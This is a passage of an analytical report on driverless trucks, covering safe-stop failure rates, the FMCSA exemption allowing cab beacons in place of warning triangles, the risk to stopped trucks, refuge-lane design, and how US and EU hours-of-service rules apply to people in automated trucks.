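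The last row shows the rate that the driverless truck in the reliability model needed. But cutting the same cable 2,995 times would only show that the truck can handle that cut cable on that road. Testing 1,000 faults once in every combination of two lanes, day and night, and wet and dry roads would require 8,000 stops. Most of these would have to be simulated, and the developer would then have to show that the simulator predicts what real trucks do.

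The mix of faults tested also affects the measured failure rate. In an invented example, 990 of every 1,000 stops on the road follow ordinary faults, and 0.1 per cent of these fail. The other ten follow a power failure, and 30 per cent of these fail. The overall failure rate on the road is therefore 0.4 per cent. Tests split equally between the two kinds of fault would give a rate of 15 per cent, and tests that left out power failures would give 0.1 per cent. Testing rare faults heavily is sensible because it helps engineers find weaknesses, but to estimate the failure rate on the road, they have to weight the results by how often each fault occurs there.

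Developers' other milestones don't fill this gap. The completion percentages for Kodiak's safety case don't show how many faults the truck has handled in tests. Land Line reported that Kodiak also delivered more than 1,300 loads for IKEA over four years with a safety observer aboard, but that count doesn't show how often a truck pulled itself over, or how often the observer stepped in before the truck had to.

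### Ten hours of flashing lights

Aurora's service figures come from reports that FMCSA asked for when it let the company use flashing beacons on the cab in place of warning triangles. FMCSA's *Parts and Accessories Necessary for Safe Operation* (2026), an April notice, summarises the first three months. Between 10 October 2025 and 9 January 2026, 34 trucks used the beacons and travelled over 500,000 miles. The beacons were on for nearly 10 hours in total. Aurora said that, to its knowledge, they had no faults, malfunctions or power problems, and no truck was involved in a collision while stopped with them on.

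The notice doesn't give the number, causes, locations or durations of the stops. Without the number, nobody can calculate a stop rate, and the possible rates vary widely.

| If the average stop lasted | Number of stops | Miles between stops |
|---|---|---|
| 5 minutes | 120 | 4,200 |
| 12 minutes | 50 | 10,000 |
| 30 minutes | 20 | 25,000 |
| 2 hours | 5 | 100,000 |

The second row matches the reliability model's invented figure of 100 takeover requests per million miles, but this doesn't support the figure, because the other rows fit the data equally well.

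Even the number of beacon activations would be a poor count of safe stops. The beacons must come on whenever the truck stops on a highway or its shoulder for any reason other than ordinary traffic, so the count would include stops that a human on board decided to make. It would also miss trucks that had a minor fault but reached a depot or truck stop.

There were probably people in many of the cabs. These 34 trucks covered more miles in three months than the nearly 440,000 driverless miles Aurora had counted in its entire history by the end of June 2026. Some of their miles must therefore have been ones that Aurora doesn't call driverless, presumably with an operator supervising. An operator can take control after a stop and drive away, but a truck with nobody aboard and the same fault might have to wait for a technician. Ten hours therefore likely underestimates the time that driverless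 trucks would spend stopped over the same distance.

The absence of collisions is welcome but proves little, because with none in 10 hours, the true rate could still be as high as one for every 3 hours and 20 minutes spent stopped, though nobody believes it is nearly that high. According to FMCSA, no operator had reported a crash under the waivers by mid-April. That covers a longer period and includes Kodiak, which had also notified the agency that it was using the waiver, but the agency's notice doesn't give the time trucks spent stopped in the later months.

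FMCSA may well have the missing numbers. Its *Waiver of Warning Device Requirements* (2025) requires each operator to report, within 30 days of the end of the waiver's term, how often, for how long, where and why it activated its beacons. The waiver also lets operators mark unpublished information as confidential business information, which the agency withholds as far as freedom of information law allows.

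Publishing those reports would allow a first estimate of how often these trucks stop, but perhaps not of how well they stop. The waiver's reporting terms cover the type of road, such as an interstate or a local road, but don't specifically cover whether the truck was on the shoulder or in a live lane. Adding that detail would give regulators the figure that matters most for q.

### Triangles, beacons and the exemption

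American law requires the driver of a truck stopped on a highway to turn on the hazard lights and, within ten minutes, put out three reflective triangles or at least six flares. Land Line's *Driverless trucks seek exemption to avoid regulatory roadblock* (2026) gives the standard layout, with one triangle about 10 feet from the truck on the traffic side, one 100 feet behind it and one 100 feet in front. On a divided highway, all three go behind the truck, the furthest at 200 feet. If a curve or the crest of a hill hides the truck, the driver puts a triangle 100 to 500 feet away in that direction.

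In December 2024, FMCSA rejected a request from Waymo and Aurora to use beacons instead (FMCSA, 2024). The request also covered variants of the design and "any configuration of similar effectiveness", which would have been hard to check. According to Land Line's *FMCSA exemption gives driverless trucks a green light* (2026), the agency objected that the request lacked the monitoring controls needed to keep highways safe. Aurora sued, then dropped the case in 2025 after FMCSA gave it a temporary waiver.

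The five-year exemption took effect on 7 October 2026 and is open to any operator of Level 4 trucks that notifies the agency and meets the conditions.

| | Warning triangles | Cab beacons under the exemption |
|---|---|---|
| Latest time after stopping | 10 minutes | 5 minutes |
| Position | On the road or shoulder, up to 500 feet away | High on the cab |
| Power | None needed | Electricity from more than one source |
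| Who sets them up | A person on foot | The truck |
| Reports to FMCSA | None specific to the triangles | Crashes within five days, and an annual report |

The five-minute limit is stricter than the waiver's ten-minute limit. Under the waiver, the truck could be up to 122 inches wide including the beacons. A standard truck is 102 inches wide, so the beacons could stick out 10 inches on each side, which should help drivers behind see them past the trailer.

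The Owner-Operator Independent Drivers Association (OOIDA) objected that the research behind the exemption request covered too few curves, hills, weather conditions, trailer types and failures, according to Land Line's *OOIDA pokes holes in driverless truck exemption request* (2026). Its point about curves is the strongest, because a light on the cab can't warn drivers who can't yet see the truck. If a truck stops in its lane just beyond a bend where drivers can see only 80 metres ahead, a car at 65 mph would reach it 2.8 seconds after it comes into view. If the driver takes 1.5 seconds to react and then brakes hard, at 7 m/s², the car still hits the truck at about 40 mph. With a warning triangle 500 feet behind the truck, the same driver would see the triangle about 230 metres, or 8 seconds, before reaching the truck and could stop comfortably.

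However, to place that triangle, a driver has to walk 500 feet back round a blind bend beside moving traffic. The walk there and back takes three to four minutes at a normal pace, plus the time needed to climb out and find the triangles. A beacon that came on immediately could give a better warning during those first few minutes, before the triangles are in place. Aurora and FMCSA also count it as a safety benefit that nobody has to leave the cab. A driverless truck could avoid part of the problem by stopping where approaching drivers can see it from far away, but after a severe fault it may not be able to choose where it stops.

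OOIDA also asked what would happen if the truck lay on its side or the lights failed. In the reply quoted by Land Line, FMCSA accepted that beacons might not work as expected in such cases, but said that triangles can fall over, and that a driver may misplace them or be too badly hurt to put them out. The comparison is fair. FMCSA had no data to suggest that beacons failed more often than triangles, but it doesn't appear to have had data showing that they failed less often either. The requirement for more than one power source partly answers OOIDA's objection, though it wouldn't help if a crash crushed the cab.

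The main evidence for the beacons is how other drivers behave. Aurora submitted two studies from 2022, one by the Virginia Tech Transportation Institute, which Waymo paid for, and one Aurora prepared itself. According to Infobae's *Estados Unidos autorizó a los camiones sin conductor a prescindir* (2026), FMCSA found from the studies it reviewed that drivers began braking or changing lanes further from the truck when they saw beacons than when they saw triangles. At night they also braked earlier and passed more slowly. Without crash data, these are the right things to measure, although companies that wanted the exemption funded or prepared both of the submitted studies.

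Infobae also reports that the agency acknowledged a lack of evidence that triangles substantially improve other drivers' reaction times. FreightWaves' *FMCSA to gauge value of truck roadside warning devices* reported that, after rejecting the first request, FMCSA planned an experiment with 256 drivers to find out whether warning devices make a meaningful difference. If triangles do little, replacing them with beacons sacrifices little safety, which makes the exemption easier to justify. But being as safe as triangles would then be a low standard, and meeting it would give the public very little information about how dangerous a stopped truck is.

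The same uncertainty came up in court in September 2026, when Kostas Giannoulias, who hauls freight by van in Texas and Oklahoma, asked a federal appeals court to halt the waivers. FMCSA replied that his case rested on speculation that he might meet a waiver truck, that it might be disabled and that the choice of warning device might then cause a crash. Land Line reported that the court refused on 5 October to suspend the waiver while it considered the case. Giannoulias asked it to reconsider, citing internal material that he said came from an Aurora employee, and Aurora asked for the material to be sealed. The allegations remain unproven. FMCSA was right that his personal risk was hard to establish, but one reason is that the number of stops isn't public.

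### When the driver has collapsed

Some trucks and coaches, particularly in Japan, have an emergency-stop function for a driver who collapses. On some coaches, a passenger can also trigger it by pressing a button. Real-world use tests these systems in a medical emergency at speed, which experiments with volunteers can't reproduce. It doesn't test a stop with a broken sensor or a failed power supply, because the vehicle is usually in good order. The results therefore apply to a Level 3 truck whose driver has fallen ill, and much less to an empty truck that stops because of a fault.

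News reports of successful stops can't be used to work out a success rate, because emergencies in which the system never started may be recorded only as crashes caused by illness. Suppose drivers of equipped coaches collapse 30 times. In 20 cases the system stops the coach safely, and in the other ten nobody presses the button and the system detects nothing. Counting only the activations gives a success rate of 100 per cent, although the system stopped the coach in only two-thirds of the emergencies. An investigator would also have to count false activations, because each one can stop a healthy driver's vehicle in traffic.

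### The danger after the truck has stopped

A stationary truck can be hit for as long as it stays there, so the reliability model understates the risk by counting every successful safe stop as harmless. The risk depends on the place, the traffic and the wait for help. The table uses invented values, with 1,000 vehicles an hour in the nearest lane.

| Where the truck stops | For how long | Vehicles that pass or approach | Chance that each one hits it | Chance of a collision |
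|---|---|---|---|---|
| On the shoulder | 2 hours | 2,000 | 1 in 1,000,000 | 0.2% |
| In a live lane | 15 minutes | 250 | 1 in 50,000 | 0.5% |
| In a live lane | 2 hours | 2,000 | 1 in 50,000 | 4% |

With these values, a truck that makes 100 shoulder stops per million miles and waits two hours each time would be hit an average of 0.2 times per million miles. A driverless truck that fails one stop in 1,000 would average 0.1 failed stops over the same distance. Collisions after perfectly executed stops would then be twice as common as failed stops, and a developer could prevent more harm by halving the wait for a technician than by eliminating failed stops.

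Real values would have to come from crash records that show whether the vehicle was on the shoulder or in a lane and how long it had been there. To calculate a risk per hour, researchers would also need the hours that other vehicles spent stopped without being hit, which crash records don't include. The reports that FMCSA collects could supply those hours for automated trucks.

Crashes further back in the queue are easier to miss. Under the waiver, a crash counts if the truck contributed to it, or allegedly did, even without touching anyone. But if a car runs into the end of a queue a kilometre behind a truck with nobody on board, the operator may never hear of it, and perhaps nobody will connect the crash to the truck.

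A truck parked on a typical three-metre shoulder is only about 95 centimetres from another truck passing in the middle of a standard lane. If the passing driver drifts one degree off course, the gap closes in 54 metres, or just under two seconds at 65 mph. The drivers most likely to drift are drowsy or distracted, so a beacon may help them less than it helps other drivers.

### Safer places to stop

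Road builders can widen that gap. García, Camacho-Torregrosa and colleagues, in *Developing geometric criteria to ensure Minimal Risk Conditions for highly automated vehicles*, examine where automated vehicles should stop. Following a 2024 report by the British Standards Institution, they rank the options from the lowest risk to the highest:

1. designated parking areas
2. lay-bys
3. hard shoulders
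4. soft shoulders
5. side roads
6. bus or cycle lanes
7. a live lane that the vehicle blocks completely

The ranking is for automated vehicles in general, and weather, traffic and cargo can change the risk of each stopping place. A soft shoulder probably ranks lower for a loaded truck.

García and colleagues propose two kinds of refuge. An emergency refuge lane runs alside the hard shoulder, on the side away from the traffic, and has room for several vehicles. A safe harbour is a parking area at a junction, away from the main carriageway. It is safer than the lane and holds more vehicles, but a damaged truck may not reach it. England already has emergency areas beside some motorways, but according to García and colleagues these have room for only one vehicle.

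A truck parked in a refuge lane beyond a three-metre shoulder would be at least 3.5 metres from a truck passing in the middle of the nearest lane. If the passing truck drifted by one degree, it would travel 200 metres, for about seven seconds, before hitting the parked one. That might give its driver time to feel a rumble strip and steer back.

García and colleagues ran the field tests for the proposed refuge lane with three cars and no trucks. The cars were between 4.2 and 4.8 metres long, and their owners drove them into a space at 10, 20 and 30 km/h, ten times at each speed. The lane standing in for the shoulder was 2.5 metres wide, and the refuge was 2.7 metres. A truck 2.6 metres wide would not have fitted in the lane and would have had 10 centimetres to spare in the refuge. An American tractor and trailer is also more than four times as long as the longest car tested. These results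 can't show how large a truck refuge should be, although the basic idea applies to trucks just as well.

García and colleagues also argue that a stopped vehicle should keep reassessing its position and move if conditions get worse, for example in a storm. This is sensible for a truck with a working automated driving system, but it conflicts with UN Regulation 157, which requires manual input before a Level 3 vehicle moves off again. The rule protects people near the truck from a faulty system that starts moving unexpectedly, but the truck may have to stay where it first stopped until help arrives.

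The British Standards Institution's report treats the trigger, the manoeuvre and the final stopping place as a single "minimal risk event", so that a system aims for the lowest overall risk. This is a better basis for judging a safe stop than the manoeuvre alone. García and colleagues' design for the refuge lane assumes that a damaged vehicle drives to it along the shoulder at no more than 30 km/h. At that speed, a refuge two kilometres ahead is four minutes away. If driving slowly along the shoulder is about as risky per minute as standing on it, the drive carries one-thirtieth of the risk of a two-hour wait there. Even if driving is ten times as risky, the truck should go on to the refuge, provided that its brakes, steering and power will last that long.

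## How working-hours rules count time in an automated truck

The law limits how long the person aboard can work, however safely the truck can stop itself. Legislators wrote the hours-of-service rules for trucks driven by people, so how the rules affect automated trucks depends on what "driving", "duty" and "rest" mean when software does the driving. American and European law differ most in how they count the time a person spends in the bunk.

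### The American limits

The main federal limits for truck drivers are in section 395.3 of the Code of Federal Regulations (2021).

| Rule | Limit |
|---|---|
| Driving time | 11 hours in a shift |
| Driving window | No driving after the 14th consecutive hour since coming on duty |
| Daily rest | 10 consecutive hours off duty before the next shift |
| Break | At least 30 consecutive minutes without driving once the driver has driven for 8 hours |
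| Weekly limit | No driving after 60 hours on duty in 7 days, or 70 hours in 8 days if the haulier operates every day |
| Weekly restart | 34 consecutive hours off duty resets the weekly count |

The 14-hour window normally keeps running whatever the driver does. Someone who comes on duty at 6 a.m. must stop driving by 8 p.m., even if they spent four hours waiting at a warehouse. They may do other work after that. Drivers who reach a weekly limit must also stop driving but may do other work. All time on duty counts towards the weekly limits.

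Until September 2020, drivers had to go off duty for the 30-minute break. Now they can spend it on work other than driving. In an automated truck, anyone who is legally on duty but not driving could therefore complete the break while the truck keeps moving. Small differences in how time counts can be worth a lot of money. FMCSA (2020) estimated that its changes to the break would save hauliers about $2.8 billion over ten years.

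Section 395.1 of the federal rules (eCFR, *Scope of rules in this part*) allows drivers up to two extra hours of driving if they meet bad weather or unusual traffic that they could not have foreseen. This could help a driver who takes over because of unexpected fog. A broken sensor probably wouldn't qualify, since the exception is for weather, road and traffic conditions.

### Splitting the ten hours

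A driver with a sleeper berth can divide the ten hours of rest into two periods. One must be at least seven consecutive hours in the berth. The other must be at least two hours, in the berth or off duty elsewhere, and the two must total at least ten hours. Neither period counts towards the 14-hour window. The combined driving time before and after each rest period must not exceed 11 hours.

For example, a fully rested driver could follow this schedule:

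| Time | Activity |
|---|---|
| 06:00–12:00 | Drives for 6 hours |
| 12:00–15:00 | Rests for 3 hours |
| 15:00–20:00 | Drives for 5 hours |
| 20:00–03:00 | Spends 7 hours in the berth |
| 03:00–09:00 | Drives for 6 hours |

The driver has driven for 17 hours out of 27, but the driving before and after any one rest period never adds up to more than 11 hours. After the second rest, the law counts driving from 15:00, when the first rest ended. The driver has driven for five hours since then and has six left.

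FMCSA's *Hours of Service Definitions* (2020) allows drivers to use the sleeper berth for less than two hours at a time, but those periods do not count towards the ten hours needed for a split rest.

### What counts as driving, duty and rest

Section 395.2, reprinted in J. J. Keller's *§395.2 Definitions* (2025), defines driving time as all time at the driving controls of a commercial vehicle in operation. It doesn't mention steering or watching the road. FMCSA's *Hours of Service Definitions* (2020) applies this definition to a driver stuck on an impassable highway and counts the delay as driving time, although the truck may not move at all. FMCSA's *Is time spent operating controls in a CMV* also treats the location of the controls as relevant when a driver uses them for something other than driving, such as lifting a container. Whether time counts as driving therefore depends more on the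 driver's position than on how much driving they are doing.

On-duty time is broader. It begins when a driver starts work or has to be ready to work, and ends when the employer releases them from work and all responsibility for it. It includes all time in or on a commercial vehicle, with three exceptions:

- resting in a parked vehicle
- resting in a sleeper berth
- riding in the passenger seat of a moving truck for up to three hours, immediately before or after at least seven consecutive hours in the berth

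Section 395.2 defines a sleeper berth by referring to equipment standards elsewhere in the regulations. A reclined driver's seat does not qualify. Time spent resting in a berth does not count as on-duty time, whether the truck is moving or parked. This allows team drivers, two people who take turns driving, to keep a truck going almost continuously.

Section 395.1 has another rule for drivers who are only travelling. If a haulier sends a driver somewhere and the driver has no responsibilities on the way, the journey counts as on-duty time unless the driver gets at least ten consecutive hours off duty on arrival, in which case the whole journey counts as off duty. This could apply to someone riding in a Level 4 truck to collect another vehicle. With the ten hours off, the ride wouldn't count towards their weekly limit, but they couldn't use the ride itself as rest and start driving as soon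 as they arrived.

### How each person's time counts in the United States

In *Safe Integration of Automated Driving Systems-Equipped Commercial Motor Vehicles* (2019), an early request for comments on possible new rules, FMCSA described how it might apply these definitions. The agency called its approach preliminary, and the notice did not change the regulations.

| Person | How the time probably counts | How settled it is |
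|---|---|---|
| Driver using driver assistance | Driving | Settled by the text |
| Safety operator in the driver's seat | Driving | Settled by the text |
| Second test operator, working in the passenger seat | On duty, not driving | Settled by the text |
| Fallback-ready user | Driving | The text and FMCSA's view agree |
| Level 4 occupant in the driver's seat | Driving, or on duty but not driving | Unsettled |
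| Level 4 occupant in the berth | Sleeper-berth time | FMCSA's preliminary view, which fits the text |
| Remote driver | Driving while in control of the truck | FMCSA's view, not explicit in the text |
| Remote assistant | Unclear | FMCSA has asked for comments |

The first two cases are easy to classify because the person is at the controls and has to watch the road, however good the software is. A safety operator who spends 11 hours at the controls without touching the wheel has still used up a full day's driving time. A second operator recording data beside them is working, so the passenger-seat exception doesn't apply.

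A fallback-ready user's time counts as driving time even while the software is driving, because the definition requires only that they be at the controls of a truck in operation. FMCSA also says that a licensed driver must be at the controls at all times at Levels 1 to 3, and that the hours rules apply. A notice in the Federal Register (2023) repeated that FMCSA saw no need to revise its rules for Levels 0 to 3. Level 3 therefore gives an American haulier no extra driving hours under the present rules.

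A fallback-ready user can't use that time freely either. Federal rules ban drivers from texting or using a handheld phone while driving, and the 2019 notice makes no exception for drivers who rely on automation. The ban therefore still applies to a truck driver at Level 3, even though Level 3 allows the driver to look away from the road.

### The occupant of a Level 4 truck

The hardest case to classify under American rules is a person in the driver's seat of a Level 4 truck who has no duty to take over. According to the 2019 notice, any time at the controls should count as driving, while time spent working without responsibility for taking control should count as on duty but not driving. A person doing paperwork in the driver's seat fits both descriptions.

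The binding text favours counting the time as driving time, because it refers to the controls and not to responsibility for using them. Moving to the passenger seat mostly resolves the problem, because the occupant is no longer at the controls, although they are still on duty apart from the three-hour exception. The answer would be even clearer in a cab with no steering wheel or pedals, because there would be no driving controls to sit at.

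This suggests that the definition fits Level 4 poorly. Two people who are equally free of responsibility could have different legal limits because they chose different seats. However, an inspector can easily check which seat someone is in, whereas responsibility depends on the system's design, the haulier's instructions and whether the truck is still within its operating conditions.

FMCSA suggested that a person in the berth record time as a team driver would. That fits the exclusion for resting in a berth, which does not require a human to be driving. The phrase about being ready to work poses a difficulty. A team driver whose shift begins at 7 p.m. can rest until then because the driver at the wheel deals with faults. If a lone occupant must respond to a takeover request at any moment, the haulier hasn't relieved them of all responsibility, and it would be hard to call their time rest.

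Older guidance gives some support for treating on-call time as off duty. In an archived version of FMCSA's *Part 395* from 2016, carrying a pager or taking a brief call from the haulier does not end off-duty status. The comparison with an automated truck works only if the truck can stop safely without its occupant, because a broken sensor at 65 mph, unlike a message about the next job, can't wait until the driver is fully awake.

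Not everyone aboard is a driver under these rules. Aurora's roadside assistance specialist, for example, may never drive a truck. But if the specialist later drives one, the hours they spent ready to help with practical problems would normally count as time on duty.

### A fifteen-hour journey

Suppose a rested driver comes on duty at 06:00 and drives manually for an hour to reach the motorway. The truck then drives itself for 12 hours, and the driver takes over at 19:00 for the last two hours. The driver's role during the automated stretch determines whether one person can legally complete the journey.

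| Role during the 12 automated hours | What happens under American rules |
|---|---|
| Fallback-ready user at the controls | The 11 hours of driving run out at 17:00, or 17:30 if the truck stops for the 30-minute break |
| Level 4 occupant working in the passenger seat | The driver may take over at 19:00 but must stop at 20:00, when the 14-hour window ends |
| Level 4 occupant resting in the berth | The driver has had more than 10 hours of rest and may start a new shift at 19:00 |

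The passenger-seat case shows why counting fewer driving hours doesn't always allow a longer working day. The driver has driven for only two hours by 20:00 but has reached the end of the window. The weekly limit can also restrict the driver, since someone on duty in the passenger seat for 12 hours a day reaches 70 hours on the sixth day, even if they have hardly driven.

The sleeper berth makes by far the biggest difference. Under FMCSA's preliminary approach, one driver and a Level 4 system could take turns driving, much as two team drivers do. The driver could spend seven hours in the berth and three in the passenger seat, then begin a new shift.

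The hours rules don't require the driver to have slept, and they set no minimum time between waking and driving, despite the risk of sleep inertia. A separate federal rule prohibits driving while ill or fatigued, so a driver can break the law even with plenty of permitted driving hours left. That rule relies mainly on the driver and the haulier to judge whether the driver is fit to drive.

A safe stop can also interrupt a rest period. If the driver has been in the berth for five hours and has to get up to look after a disabled truck, that work counts as on-duty time. The five hours can still serve as the shorter part of a split rest, but the driver needs at least seven consecutive hours in the berth later for the longer part.

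The record of those hours can also be wrong. Most American long-haul trucks must have an electronic logging device, which automatically records driving when the truck moves but can't detect whether a person or software is steering. Team drivers can log which of them is at the wheel. If a lone occupant is in the berth, there is no other person to assign the driving to, so the haulier would need an accepted way to show that the automated driving system was in control.

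### Remote drivers and remote assistants

A remote driver controls the truck from somewhere else. The definition of driving time refers to a vehicle's driving controls but doesn't say they must be inside the vehicle. FMCSA's 2019 notice treats a person operating a truck remotely as driving, and the 2023 Federal Register notice says the hours rules should continue to apply to remote drivers who can take control on a public road.

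A remote driver who took over 20 trucks for 15 minutes each during a shift would accumulate five hours of driving time. Time spent waiting at the desk would still be on-duty time, because the driver has to be ready to work, and the 14-hour window would keep running. It is less clear whether waiting at a console already connected to a moving truck counts as being "at the driving controls". If it does, nearly the whole shift could be driving time.

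A remote assistant gives the automated driving system information or advice but does not steer or brake. In 2023, FMCSA asked whether drug testing, medical requirements and limits on working hours should apply to remote assistants, and whether to limit how many trucks each one handles at a time. Their work fits poorly into the definition of driving time because they never operate the controls, but a tired assistant can still make a mistake, such as approving an unsafe path around an obstacle. Limiting shift length might make more sense than limiting driving time.

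When nobody is in the cab or driving remotely, no driver is accumulating hours, and working-hours rules don't limit how long the software may operate.

### The European limits

In the European Union, Regulation (EC) No 561/2006 sets the main limits.

| Rule | Limit |
|---|---|
| Daily driving | 9 hours, or 10 hours up to twice a week |
| Weekly driving | 56 hours, and no more than 90 hours in any two consecutive weeks |
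| Break | 45 minutes after 4.5 hours of driving, which the driver may split into 15 minutes followed by 30 |
| Daily rest | 11 hours in each 24-hour period, which the driver may reduce to 9 hours up to three times between weekly rests |
| Weekly rest | Normally 45 hours, with reductions to as little as 24 hours under certain conditions |

A driver can also split a regular daily rest into three hours followed by nine. Directive 2002/15/EC separately limits working time, which includes other work such as loading, to an average of 48 hours a week and a maximum of 60 in any one week.

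European law is less generous than American law to a second crew member in a moving truck. When at least two drivers share the driving, each must take a daily rest of at least nine hours within 30 hours of the end of their last rest. This lets the truck operate for up to 21 hours, compared with 13 for a lone driver taking the normal daily rest, or 15 with the reduced one. A crew member may take the 45-minute break while the other drives, as long as the one on break doesn't help.

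However, the crew member can't count a night in the moving bunk as daily rest. When drivers work as a team, the directive counts time spent beside the driver or on the bunk while the truck is moving as a "period of availability", which is neither working time nor rest. A European team therefore has to stop the truck for its daily rest, whereas an American team can take turns sleeping on the road.

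### Applying the European rules

The European regulation defines a driver as a person who drives the vehicle, even briefly, or who is carried in it to be available for driving if necessary. This covers a person using driver assistance and a safety operator at the wheel, and their time counts as driving. It also covers a Level 4 occupant who will drive after the motorway exit. The rules on breaks and rest therefore apply to that occupant, though not all of their time is necessarily driving time.

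The regulation is less explicit about a fallback-ready user. It defines driving time as the duration of driving activity recorded by the recording equipment or the driver, but doesn't specify whether staying ready to take over, without supervising, is a driving activity. The tachograph, the device that records drivers' hours in Europe, registers driving for the card in the driver's slot whenever the truck moves. The safest reading is therefore that all of this time counts as driving, but that interpretation is based partly on how the equipment works.

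The break rules are a poor fit for someone riding alone in a Level 4 truck. The rule allowing breaks in a moving truck requires another driver, and a driver has to be a person, so a literal reading excludes software. The occupant might argue that they meet the general definition of a break because they do no work and use the time only to recover, but the specific requirement for another driver weakens that argument.

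The more generous 30-hour period has the same limitation, because it requires at least two drivers in the truck and an automated driving system doesn't count as one. The rule on periods of availability applies expressly to people driving in a team, so it doesn't settle how to count a lone driver's time in the bunk. But the regulation defines rest as an uninterrupted period that drivers can spend as they wish. Someone who can't leave a moving truck and has to drive it later would have difficulty meeting that definition.

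On this cautious reading, the driver on the fifteen-hour journey could not start afresh at 19:00 after 12 hours in the bunk. They would have to park and take a daily rest first, or hand the last two hours to someone else. With a Level 3 system, UN Regulation 157 rules out riding in the bunk.

The regulation doesn't mention remote drivers. Its definition of a driver may well include them, since they drive the vehicle, but they aren't in the truck with the tachograph. A remote driver who switches between several trucks would need a way to combine the records, and the regulation doesn't specify one.

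### Pending changes

FMCSA's planned rule on automated trucks may make American law clearer, but it is late. The agency began asking for public comments in 2018 and sent a draft proposal to the White House for review in December 2023. In July 2026, Wolfe (2026), in *FMCSA's 2026 regulatory agenda*, still listed the proposal as forthcoming. The government had scheduled it for August, but Lockridge (2026), in *What DOT’s Automated Vehicle Strategy Means for Trucking*, reported that FMCSA had not published it by 3 September, when the Department of Transportation released its national strategy. The strategy gave no new date.

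FMCSA's proposal on operating automated trucks had probably still not appeared by early November. Land Line's *DOT clearing path for driverless vehicles* described the exemption for warning beacons and a separate NHTSA proposal on vehicle lights at that time, but did not mention an FMCSA proposal. That is only weak evidence, since the article was mainly about the lights.

Publication might not settle the hours question. According to Lockridge, the official agenda lists driver licensing, drug and alcohol testing, driving requirements, vehicle equipment, and inspection and maintenance among the subjects the rule could change. Hours of service are not on that list, although she names them as one of the problems with applying the current rules to driverless trucks. FMCSA would also have to take public comment on any proposal before making it binding.

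Congress could act before FMCSA does. The proposed BUILD America 250 Act addresses both fallback-ready users and remote drivers, and if it becomes law, its wording will take precedence over FMCSA's preliminary views. Its effect on working hours will depend on whether it classes a fallback-ready user's time as driving and whether it applies the existing limits to remote drivers. Until then, a haulier should plan on those limits applying to both groups.

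Article 9a of Regulation 561/2006 required the European Commission to report by 31 December 2025 on the use of automated driving systems in the member states, focusing on how these systems might affect the rules on driving time and rest. The Commission also had to propose changes to the law if appropriate. It is unclear whether the Commission has delivered the report. The article itself doesn't relax any limit on drivers' hours.

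## Whether automated driving can justify longer hours

Under FMCSA's preliminary view, a person could log a night in the berth of a self-driving truck as rest, though they may not actually rest. Hours limits exist to keep tired people from driving, so automation can justify a longer journey only if the person aboard can sleep while the truck drives. To sleep undisturbed, they must have no duty to help the truck, so it must be able to handle every fault, and every limit of its operating conditions, without them.

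### When riding can count as rest

A fallback-ready user's hours can't count as rest, because the user may have only ten seconds to answer a takeover request under UN Regulation 157 and so can't sleep. In UDV's experiment with car drivers, even rested people got tired sooner with automation than when they steered themselves. This weakens the argument a haulier might make that waiting is easier than driving and should use up the daily limit more slowly, perhaps at half the rate.

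An occupant of a Level 4 truck can pass the test if the system works as Level 4 requires. One practical check is whether the developer would send the same truck down the same road that night with the cab empty. If it would, the driving doesn't depend on the occupant, who can sleep. Otherwise, the system still depends on the occupant, whatever level the developer claims.

The proposed BUILD America 250 Act would put a similar distinction into law. According to FreightWaves' *BUILD America 250 Act hands AV trucks a fed framework*, the manufacturer of a Level 4 or 5 truck would take on a human driver's duties for real-time driving. Fallback-ready users who perform the driving task would need a commercial licence and would remain subject to existing federal safety rules.

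Some interruptions to the occupant's sleep are acceptable, as long as nobody is in danger if the occupant sleeps through them. Human co-drivers sleep in moving trucks even though a breakdown may get them out of bed. A truck that has pulled over with a burst tyre can wake its occupant safely, as long as they don't have to drive off at once. But a motorway shoulder is a dangerous place to wait, so the haulier needs someone else who can recover the truck. Otherwise the occupant will feel pressure to move it while half asleep.

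How often this would happen depends on the stop rate. At the reliability model's invented rate of one request every 10,000 miles, a truck that drives itself for 600 miles has about a 6 per cent chance of interrupting its occupant's rest. The stop rates worked out earlier from Aurora's beacon hours range from one every 4,200 miles to one every 100,000, which would make the chance anywhere from 13 per cent down to 0.6 per cent.

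A driver can sleep before a planned handover if the truck wakes them early enough. Someone woken from stable sleep needs at least ten minutes, in which a truck at 60 mph travels ten miles. It would travel 20 miles in the 20 minutes generally advised. Someone short of sleep may need more than an hour. In the United States, the three-hour exception means the driver could spend this time in the passenger seat without losing legal rest. If the driver still isn't fit to drive at the exit, or doesn't wake up, the truck has to park somewhere it can stay for hours.

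### A 1,000-mile trip

At a steady 60 mph, a 1,000-mile trip takes 16.7 hours of driving. Suppose the driver drives the first 3 hours, the truck drives itself for 10 hours, and the driver drives the last 3.7. The table shows how long the trip takes under American rules, depending on how those 10 hours count.

| Arrangement | Total time | What determines it |
|---|---|---|
| One driver, no automation | 27.2 hours | 16.7 hours of driving, 10 off duty and a 0.5-hour break |
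| Automated hours count as sleeper-berth time | 16.7 hours | The driver can start a new shift after 10 hours in the berth |
| Automated hours count as driving | 27.2 hours | The 11-hour driving limit comes after 8 automated hours |
| Automated hours count as on duty, not driving | 26.7 hours | The 14-hour window closes an hour after the driver takes over |

If the automated hours count as driving, the load arrives no sooner, even though the haulier has paid for the technology. If the driver spends them doing paperwork in the passenger seat, the trip is only half an hour shorter, because the paperwork also counts as the break. If they count as sleeper-berth time, the trip is ten and a half hours shorter. Two human drivers sharing the truck would save the same amount of time, so the gain comes from letting software replace the second driver.

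The saving grows over a week. The driver is on duty for 6.7 hours per trip, so the limit of 70 hours in 8 days allows about 10.5 trips, or 10,500 miles. A solo driver at the same speed could cover at most 4,200 miles. These figures leave out loading and other work, but they show how strong the commercial incentive would be.

However, the law counts hours in the berth, not hours of sleep, so the log shows ten hours of rest whether or not the driver sleeps. If the driver gets up at 5 a.m. and sets off at 6, they enter the berth at 9 a.m., when few people could fall asleep again after a night's sleep. If they lie awake until they take the wheel at 7 p.m., they will have been awake for almost 18 hours when they arrive at 10.40 p.m. A driver who sets off at 9 p.m. instead can sleep between midnight and 10 a.m.

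Repeating the trip without a pause would be worse. Each rest would begin 16.7 hours after the previous one began, so bedtime would come more than seven hours earlier each time, which is faster than the body clock can adjust.

The driver may not need ten hours in the berth to finish in 16.7 hours. If FMCSA's preliminary view holds, the driver could work in the passenger seat for seven hours and lie in the berth for three. Those three hours would count as the shorter part of a split rest and would not count against the 14-hour window, provided the driver spent at least seven hours in the berth after arriving. This would be legal, but the driver would drive the last 220 miles at the end of a long working day, after three hours' sleep at best.

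### Woken after six hours

Suppose a fault wakes the driver after six hours in the berth and the automation can't be restarted. The truck has covered 540 miles in nine hours, and the remaining 460 miles will take 7.7 hours of manual driving.

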